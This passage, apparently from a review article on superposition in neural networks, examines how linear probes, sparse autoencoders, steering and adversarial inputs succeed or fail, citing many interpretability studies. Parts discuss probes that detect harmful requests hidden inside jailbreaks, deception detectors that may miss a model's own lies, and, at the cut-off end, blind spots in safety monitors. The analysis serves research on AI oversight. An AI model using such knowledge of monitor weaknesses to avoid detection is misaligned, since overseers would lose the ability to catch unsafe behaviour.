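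A probe can do better than a single neuron because v can point in any direction, including one that cancels known overlaps. Suppose the direction for "hacking" is (1, 0) and the direction for "code" is (0.6, 0.8). Measuring along the hacking direction gives 0.6 for a text about ordinary code, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If the training texts include hacking and code both separately and together, the probe can learn v = (1, −0.75). Its output is then 1 for hacking and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for code.

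Two other features also overlap with hacking, but no training text contains them: "chemistry", with direction (0.6, −0.8), and "fiction", with direction (−0.6, 0.8).

| Active features | In the training texts? | Reading along hacking's own direction | Reading of the trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Code | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hacking and code | yes | 1.6 | 1 |
| Chemistry | no | 0.6 | 1.2 |
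| Hacking and fiction | no | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The probe corrects the false alarm on code, but the negative weight it uses to do so doubles the false reading from chemistry and pushes the reading for hacking in fiction further below the threshold. Testing the probe on held-out texts from the same collection would not reveal either error.

In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a probe could in principle cancel up to 4,095 other features exactly. Training pushes it to cancel only those that vary in the training texts and would otherwise cause errors there. Cancellation also lengthens v, here from 1 to 1.25, so features with random directions disturb the reading 25% more. A probe's advantage over a neuron is therefore most reliable on texts that combine features in the same ways as its training data.

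### Whether the information is present

A probe's high score on new texts can support the claim that the activations contain information about the property. People often also infer that the probe detects this property rather than a correlated one, or that the model uses the property, but each of these claims needs its own test.

Even the claim that the information is present needs a control, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. A linear probe can fit any labels, including random ones, if its 1,024 training examples have linearly independent activation vectors, which a stream of 3,584 dimensions easily allows. Testing the probe on held-out texts can reveal this memorising, but not whether the probe has only learned which words go with which label.

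In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could learn by memorising labels for individual words. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model older than most transformers, to identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

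A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task whose labels had nothing to do with grammar. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did almost as well on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Measuring selectivity also changed their comparison of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

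*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. The control therefore measures only this shortcut, and a probe for a different property may be able to use others.

Researchers have since designed controls for the specific shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into a run would lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed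 this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

#### Probes on random networks

Another control keeps the labels but gives the network random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. A good probe score on a random network is the equivalent result, because that network cannot have learned anything.

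The paper's test trains the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The test gave different results for three properties:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, a small language model, beat guessing by a wide margin. In no layer did the trained network score significantly better than the random copies.
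- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers passed the test.
- **Location of places.** Probes on Pythia-160m predicted latitude and longitude from place names. Here the copies kept the trained word embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers above them reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly, a clear difference by the end of the model.

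The test can show whether training added anything this probe can read to a layer. A random network still gives different words different vectors, and a probe trained on those vectors can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. A probe can therefore fail the test even when the information is present. For parts of speech, much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

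### Whether the probe reads the right feature

A probe may also rely on a correlate of the property. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may identify words instead. The most direct test uses examples in which the correlate does not predict the property, such as words that can be nouns or verbs, but ordinary data may contain few of them.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, control for correlated properties by reversing the usual probe. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of known properties, and they measure how much of the variation it leaves unexplained. They then remove one set of properties, refit the probe and measure again. Suppose grammar and word meaning together leave 40% of the variation unexplained. If removing grammar raises this to 43%, grammar explains 3 percentage points of the variation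 that word meaning does not. If the figure stays at 40%, an ordinary probe for grammar may have been relying on word meaning.

In BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, grammar and word meaning each made a separate contribution, and word meaning contributed more. This is evidence against the idea that probes detect grammar only through words, but it is not conclusive. Shen and colleagues represented each word with a fixed vector from another system, so the contribution attributed to grammar could include word information that those vectors missed.

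The method also shows that a probe can score well on a feature that explains little of the variation in a layer. In a wav2vec2 model fine-tuned to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still detect speech sounds in the top layers, although speech sounds explained a negligible share of the variation there and speaker identity explained nearly all of it. A feature with a small share may still matter, because a later layer could read it as easily as the probe did. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and cannot establish what the model does with a feature.

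### Whether the model uses it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed the networks for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one experiment, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer.

Probes could still identify tense in new sentences. For one network, the score was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the score for a similar network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. In a synthetic task, networks even retained properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

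These networks were much simpler than a transformer, but the argument does not depend on the architecture. A layer can carry information that later layers do not use. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. But removing a feature's direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

### How sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition

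A sparse autoencoder can be trained on activations alone, without anyone first having to think of a property and label it, as a probe requires. If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, a dictionary of directions that can rebuild every vector from only a few entries might recover the network's features.

An encoder calculates the strength of each dictionary unit from the activation vector h as fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ), and a decoder rebuilds h as a constant plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total strength of the units. Some designs limit the number of active units instead of using this penalty. Like a single neuron, the encoder cannot carry out the search that sparse optimisation uses to separate crowded combinations.

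Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. Their dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million units, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The researchers found units that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and others that responded to errors in code, sycophancy and deception.

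The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest may contain noise, features too rare for the dictionary to learn, or structure that is not a sum of directions. Making the dictionary larger gave diminishing returns. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million units fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Splitting and absorption

A single feature may also end up in several units, which is called splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B with one unit for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds both units, but a detector that used only one would miss tokens that start with the other form of the letter.

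Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose s and t are perpendicular vectors of length 1, where s represents "starts with S" and t represents the specific word "short". The activation vector is s for "sun" and s + t for "short". A dictionary with one unit for s and another for t reconstructs both activation vectors perfectly. The penalty is 1 for "sun" and 2 for "short", which needs both units.

Training can lower this penalty by pointing the second unit along s + t. That unit can then rebuild "short" on its own, at a strength of about 1.41, if the first unit is inactive. The first unit is inactive for "short" if its encoder reads along s − t, which gives 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the unit for "starts with S" no longer activates for "short".

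Since s and t are perpendicular, they do not interfere in the network, and the dictionary's training alone causes the miss. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the rarer feature's unit absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's unit did not activate when both were present.

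The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One unit fired on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", although a linear probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A unit for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction aligned with the probe about a fifth as well as the "S" unit's did, but it fired about five times as strongly. Zeroing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the probe's direction was removed from that unit, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that this unit carried.

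An auditor who checked every text on which the main unit fired would see words beginning with "S" and find nothing wrong. The failure appears only in texts where the unit does not fire, and finding it requires labels from another source. A general unit for deception could look equally reliable even if it failed to fire on one kind of deception because a more specific unit fired instead.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts a case only when the main units are completely inactive and a single other unit dominates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that also counts partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families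 of concepts.

### Good scores from random directions

Researchers do not know the true features of a language model, so they usually judge a dictionary by indirect scores. These include how well it reconstructs the model's activations and how well a written description of each unit predicts when it fires. Two studies have tested whether good scores require a dictionary of learned features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of units from the random models worked about as well as descriptions of units from the trained ones. The gap was larger in small models, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

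In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models, units in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Specific words are rare in text, so they are already sparse features of the input, and an autoencoder can find them in a random network's activations. A dictionary can therefore get a high description score even if its units only detect particular words.

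In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, each design accounted for about 71% of the variance. Yet three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only three features.

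The artificial data were very crowded, because the test used about as few dimensions as sparse optimisation can work with. That minimum is about k log(m/k), or 101 for these numbers. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations between features to make real networks harder than their test, but less crowding could make them easier. The low recovery rates are best read as proof that a dictionary can reconstruct data well and still learn the wrong features, not as an estimate of how often this happens.

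They then trained restricted autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored nearly as well as an unrestricted autoencoder on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with one unit (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

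This restriction is loose, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have one of about 0.02. Completely fixed random decoder directions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse at reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and editing (0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74). But at one sparsity level they matched the trained dictionary at detecting a concept with one unit, with both scoring 0.70. With 73,728 units to choose from, some will line up with any given concept by chance, so finding one that detects a concept is weak evidence that the dictionary has learned it.

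### Probes against dictionaries

If sparse autoencoders recover a model's own features, detectors built from them should have an advantage when training data are poor or new data differ from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on up to 128 of the autoencoder units that differed most between the two classes, and compared it with ordinary probes on the raw activations.

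To avoid picking winners after the fact, the researchers imagined someone who chooses the best method for each task on validation data, and checked whether that person's test results improved when dictionary probes were among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the person would have picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average. Dictionary probes also gave no advantage when there were few examples or very unequal classes. They gave none with incorrect labels either, which the researchers tested with a direct comparison.

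On eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by switching the language. Dictionary probes often lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight units included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments, which had presumably become associated with the label by accident. In two tasks, keeping only the unit with the most relevant description improved the AUC on the changed texts, by 0.024 and 0.052. Readable units can therefore help a person find an accidental correlation that would be hard to see in a probe's thousands of weights. In other tests of this advantage, the researchers got similar results with simple methods that did not use dictionaries.

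### Harmful intent in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a more demanding test of transfer in 2025. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text added to get past a model's safety training. The harmless examples included dangerous-looking requests placed in a harmless frame, such as a question about the number of words in the request. The 3,850 test examples came from different datasets than the training examples and used different jailbreaks and harmless frames.

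Ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly, even on the new data. A single dictionary unit could not fit even the training examples. About 20 units together fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap.

In another comparison, the researchers trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the vectors instead of the originals. These probes did significantly worse on the new data, so the part of the vectors that the dictionary did not reconstruct contained information useful for detecting harmful intent.

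Smith and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the linear probes' success. The model may represent harmful intent as a feature that the dictionary failed to learn, or it may have no such feature, and the probes may have combined many others. In the second case, a probe could fail on a new combination of those features even if it had passed every test so far.

The choice of training data probably contributed to the result. The researchers included harmful requests in disguise and harmless requests with alarming words, so the probe could reduce its training error by cancelling the effects of both the disguise and the vocabulary. They also had to remove accidental clues, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, which they had found with the help of dictionary units. A probe trained on plain harmful and harmless requests might have learned those clues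 and transferred much less well. The test jailbreaks were new to the probe, but nobody had designed them to evade it.

New data can also differ in length. One of the best methods took the highest reading from any token in the prompt. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false reading above the threshold, a 50-token prompt would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and a 1,000-token document about 63% of the time. Smith and colleagues avoided long jailbreaks because these slowed the experiments, so a threshold chosen on their prompts might not suit long conversations.

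The DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this and similar studies, including one by Kantamneni and colleagues. The two studies are not fully independent, since Neel Nanda took part in both. The team still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and finding flaws in datasets, where a researcher does not yet know which property to label. They also thought that linear probes could already monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

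Transfer is harder to test for deception than for harmful requests. The person who writes a request knows whether it is harmful, but a false statement counts as deception only if the model represents it as false and is trying to mislead. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring too much from their units for deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A probe trained on stories about liars could transfer perfectly to new stories and still fail to detect the model's own lies.

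## Interventions: steering, ablation and adversarial inputs

Interventions give stronger evidence about interference than probes do, because researchers change the activations along one feature's direction and measure the effect on the output. If directions overlap in a way that affects the output, changing one feature should also change behaviour that depends on others. Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run, and ablation removes one. Adversarial inputs are ordinary inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error, and they can cause errors through the same overlaps without anyone editing the activations directly.

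### How a change to one feature reaches another

If a researcher adds α times the direction wᵢ to the activation vector h, the reading of feature j becomes

wⱼ · (h + αwᵢ) = wⱼ · h + α(wᵢ · wⱼ)

Steering one feature also changes the readings of features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose the directions for "formal" and "optimistic" have an overlap of 0.2, and a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. Adding the "formal" direction at strength 1 raises the "optimistic" reading of a neutral text from 0 to 0.2, which is too low to have an effect. At strength 4 the reading rises to 0.8, and the layer treats the text as optimistic as well as formal. Subtracting the "formal" direction at strength 4 lowers the "optimistic" reading of an optimistic text from 1 to 0.2, so the layer no longer treats it as optimistic.

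Strong steering can disturb many features even when each overlap is tiny. In the earlier example with a million features, 100 of them active, steering one feature at strength 10 adds as much variance as another 100 active features would, because 10² = 100. False readings would rise from about 700 to about 12,000.

Ablating feature i subtracts (wᵢ · h)wᵢ, the part of the activation vector h along wᵢ. If feature j is active at strength 1 and its direction has an overlap of c with wᵢ, its reading after the ablation is 1 − c², whether or not feature i was active. Ablation therefore removes feature i's interference but also weakens feature j. An overlap of 0.1 reduces the reading by 1%, while an overlap of 0.6 reduces it by 36%.

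Ablation can be selective. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. Removing 55 dictionary units that a person judged irrelevant to profession raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 24% to 76%. Removing 55 random units made no difference.

The steering formula makes testable predictions about side effects. They should grow in proportion to the strength of steering and reverse when its sign does. Because wᵢ · wⱼ equals wⱼ · wᵢ, steering feature i should also shift feature j exactly as much as steering feature j shifts feature i.

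### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of these predictions in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, such as concision and refusal, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they took the average activations on prompts that express it, subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it, and used the difference as a steering direction. In each model, about 50 of these directions reliably changed the intended behaviour. They steered with each of these at five strengths, and a separate language model scored every output for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

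Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested had a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

The cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Many effects were also not mutual. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, has the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both results.

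Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similarly weak relationship between cosine similarity and side effects in four other models. He steered seven behaviours in turn, at the same relative strength, and measured the effect on the other six. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the side effects was 0.29, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of behaviours identically. When he ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04. Cosine similarity therefore gave some indication of whether steering one behaviour would increase or decrease another, but almost none of how much.

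These results show that the simple formula is incomplete, but overlap could still cause many of the side effects. Garg and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of vector implies that a later layer may read a behaviour along a different direction from the one that best induces it. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i and rⱼ is the vector along which the later layer reads behaviour j, the spillover from i to j is α(vᵢ · rⱼ). The spillover from j to i is α(vⱼ · rᵢ), which can have the opposite sign.

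Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this idea. They trained a probe for each behaviour, and used unsteered text to fit a linear map from the activations at the steering layer to those four or five layers later. They then applied the map to each steering vector and used the inner product of the result with each probe as the forecast. For steering vectors whose effects they had not used in making the forecast, its rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

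A steering vector's overlap with a suitable reading vector predicts its side effects better than its overlap with other steering vectors does. But two measurements of the side effects on different prompts had correlations above 0.8, so most of the repeatable variation was left unpredicted.

### Other explanations for side effects

Some side effects would occur even if every direction were perpendicular, because the behaviours themselves are related. For example, a thorough answer will usually explain more and be less concise. Ong and colleagues found that a single contrast between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. But response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, and similarity between the written definitions of two behaviours predicted almost nothing. In unsteered text, the main pattern among the behaviours explained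 only 9–10% of the variation. Related meanings therefore explain some of the side effects, but steering also seems to link behaviours that are less closely linked in unsteered text.

Steering with random directions helps to distinguish accidental overlap between features from systematic relationships. If most side effects came from incidental interference between unrelated features, a random vector of the same length should cause them too. In Ong and colleagues' control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, a small fraction of the typical side effect. This suggests that most of the measured side effects came from structure in the model or in the behaviours, rather than from the accidental overlaps described by the random-direction theory. Small accidental changes to individual features could still have occurred without altering any of the 67 scores.

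#### Removing the overlap

A more direct control removes the measured overlap before steering. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took one behaviour's steering vector and, at every layer, subtracted its component along another behaviour's direction. The adjusted vector still produced the intended behaviour, but it also still produced the other one, at rates of up to 60–80% in the three cases tested. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) made similar adjustments to steering vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits, which depended substantially on one another. According to Ong and colleagues, making these vectors perpendicular did not stop one trait from affecting another.

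This control removes only the overlap with the researcher's estimate of a direction. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0), the estimated direction for the other behaviour is (0.6, 0.8), and a later layer reads that behaviour along (0.8, 0.6). Before the adjustment, steering at strength 1 shifts the reading by 0.8. The adjustment changes the steering vector to (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the estimated direction but still shifts the reading by about 0.22. A side effect that remains after the control could therefore come from the remaining overlap, from related meanings or from later layers.

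The estimate may also be poor because no single direction represents the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the pairs of examples used to build a steering vector give similar directions. It argues that when they do not, adding a fixed vector approximates the behaviour poorly and should not be expected to control it reliably. Checking this first would show which vectors are worth using in a test of overlap.

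#### Steering too hard

Steering too strongly can damage the model in general, changing many behaviours at once. Raj limited the strength of steering so that scores on three standard benchmarks would fall by no more than three percentage points. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems that he had not used to choose the limit still fell by about ten points on average, though the fall was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and the damage was closely related to the strength of steering, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

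Reversing the direction of steering can reveal this kind of damage. When models wrote free-form answers in Raj's tests, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4. A linear effect would have raised the score in one direction and lowered it in the other. Shi and colleagues describe a clearer failure in image generators, where researchers tried to erase concepts by strongly suppressing dictionary units. This pushed the lengths of at least 45% of the modified activations outside their normal range, and 43–61% of the images had visible defects, compared with 1–2% without suppression.

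Raj also compared his steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, with vectors built from shuffled labels, and with random vectors adjusted to disrupt unrelated outputs by the same amount. The real vectors changed the intended behaviour by about 12 percentage points on average, while the controls had almost no average effect. This is good evidence that the intended effects depend on the direction of the vector. Each side effect would need the same controls to show that it, too, was more than general damage.

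Oversteering is less likely to explain Ong and colleagues' results, because they used only steering strengths at which the text remained coherent, and the scores changed roughly in proportion to the strength.

#### Non-linear effects downstream

Changing one feature can also change another in later layers, even if the two don't overlap where the researcher intervened. For instance, a neuron that combines "formal" with "medical question" might add a warning when both are present. Hewitt's pairs of vectors steered a model towards one task when added separately but towards an unrelated task when added together, which shows that such effects can differ greatly from a simple sum.

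Ong and colleagues tested how much non-linearity in the layers just after steering contributed to the prediction errors by replacing their linear forecast of the activations with the actual change that steering caused. The side-effect predictions improved noticeably in one model and hardly at all in the others. Non-linearity in those layers was therefore probably not the main source of error, though the test did not cover the remaining layers.

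The most decisive control would cancel the spillover while leaving the steering in place. Researchers could find the components that read feature j, subtract α(vᵢ · rⱼ) from their readings alone, and run the rest of the model on the steered activations. The side effect should disappear if overlap caused it; otherwise, later computation or related meaning would be the better explanation. This test requires the model's actual reading vectors, which are much harder to find than steering vectors.

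### Training features to overlap less

Another way to test the role of overlap is to reduce it and see whether interventions become more precise. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, first derived a limit on the spillover for a simplified model with a linear readout. The average squared difference between the intended and actual outputs is at most a constant times

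(d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

where d is the number of features, μ is their average squared overlap, K is the number active, σ² is the variance of their strengths and δ is the size of the intervention. Halving the average squared overlap halves this limit. In the researchers' own simulation the actual errors were well below it, so it is better as a reason to expect improvement than as a prediction of its size.

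They then inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so that all information had to pass through it. While training the autoencoder, they penalised the squared overlaps between its units' directions. They then froze those directions and fine-tuned the language model around them on mathematics problems. A stronger penalty reduced the overlap but could not remove it, because 65,536 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a stream of 2,304 dimensions.

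To test the result, Miller and colleagues found 12 units for men's first names and used 30 word problems about men. Whenever the unit for one name became active, they switched it off and switched on the unit for another, which gave 3,960 combinations. Ideally, the model would write the same solution with the new name.

| Measure after swapping names | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
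| New name appears in the answer | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Share of the original text that survives, in order | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Change in which units are active (0 means none) | 0.222 | 0.214 |

The new name appeared more often with each increase in the penalty, while accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. The old name almost always disappeared, with or without the penalty. In one case, the researchers replaced the unit for "Mike" with one that responded to aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still reached the correct answer of 624.

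The first measure shows that the intended edit worked more often, but not that it caused less disturbance. The other two come closer to measuring spillover, and they improved only slightly. At the two weaker penalties, both were worse than with no penalty, even though the name swaps already succeeded more often. Tests that swapped animals and locations also gave mixed results. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, a stronger penalty again made the new name appear more often and the old name remain less often.

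The experiment supports the claim that lower overlap can make edits more reliable, but it provides weaker evidence that lower overlap keeps edits isolated. A person's name does not affect the answer to a word problem, so swapping names was unlikely to reveal damage to the model's reasoning. Miller and colleagues trained only one Gemma model at each penalty setting, and their error bars do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

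The method also had drawbacks. For Gemma, the two stages of training took about 24 hours on four large GPUs, and the model had to adapt to a narrow range of mathematics problems. With the strongest penalty, the autoencoder used only about two-thirds as many units as it did with no penalty, so some of the reduction in interference may have come from representing fewer features.

### Small changes to the input

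Image classifiers can mistake a truck for a car after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Superposition may explain this. Suppose 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "car", and a change to the image raises each of them by 0.05. Each contributes 0.005 to the "car" reading, but together they add 0.5. Natural images almost never activate so many unrelated features in just this combination, so ordinary training does little to prevent the error.

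Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that their toy networks became more vulnerable to adversarial inputs as the networks represented more features per dimension, but they hesitated to extend the idea to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea further in networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for one dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. The dip fits the theory because a ReLU can remove the interference within each pair.

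#### Predicting the errors from the geometry

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026; first posted in October 2025 under another title), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues asked whether the overlaps between features could predict which input changes would fool a network. In their toy task, each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. Because they knew this rule, they could check that a changed input still had the same correct answer. The network had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

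According to the theory, the most effective change alters each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its class's direction overlaps with the target class's direction minus the original class's direction. The changes found by a standard search had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Much of this agreement follows from the set-up, because the network was linear and the search followed the slope of the network's error.

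Their other toy experiments are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial input. Adding classes without widening the network made it less robust. When the researchers forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. Changes that fooled one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the features were independent, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data led both networks to learn the same arrangement.

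Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classification. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack that changed the classification from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual patterns.

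| Image set | Classes | Narrowest layer | Correlation | Widest layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 dimensions | 0.89 | 10 dimensions | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 dimensions | 0.61 | 100 dimensions | 0.34 |

With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps explained about 79% of the variation in these side effects, but with ten dimensions they explained less than 3%. Some agreement is almost unavoidable in two dimensions, because an attack can push in so few directions. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate on normal images, at 59% compared with 89%.

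A strong correlation did not require a narrow layer. In networks without one, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers could also fool the wider networks, although overlaps among the classes predicted little about how. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create this vulnerability but not necessary for it. Their image results concern class directions in the final layer and provide much less evidence about interference among the unnamed features in earlier layers.

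### Why robust networks have less superposition

If interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs, training them to resist such inputs should reduce interference. Gorton and Lewis found that this training lowered the number of features per dimension in their toy networks. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately in its more robust versions. They took this as a sign of less superposition, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and they could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed. Shi and colleagues note that studies using different indirect measures have found different trends.

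In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop features. He used the same toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The weak features were meant to represent patterns that small changes can easily disrupt. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

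The result is clean largely because of the experiment's design. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so an error of the same relative size counted 900 times as much in the loss. The permitted changes were scaled to the whole input, which the strong features dominated, so a permitted change could easily overwhelm a weak feature. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which he already knew adversarial training made networks drop more features. The experiment shows that dropping features can explain the fall in superposition, but not that it is the explanation in a real classifier.

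If his explanation is right, robustness and lower superposition may both result from the network representing fewer features, so the link between them is weaker evidence that interference caused the original errors. To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers would need to reduce it in a network of fixed width while keeping the same features and the same performance on ordinary inputs, then measure whether the network became more robust to adversarial inputs. Shi and colleagues list this as an open question. Miller and colleagues suggest that their overlap penalty might improve robustness but did not test it against adversarial inputs.

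## What safety audits and monitors can miss

People who judge whether a model is safe rely mainly on capability tests, monitors that check its text or activations while it is in use, and audits that search for unwanted or hidden behaviour. Overlapping features could contribute to four kinds of mistake:

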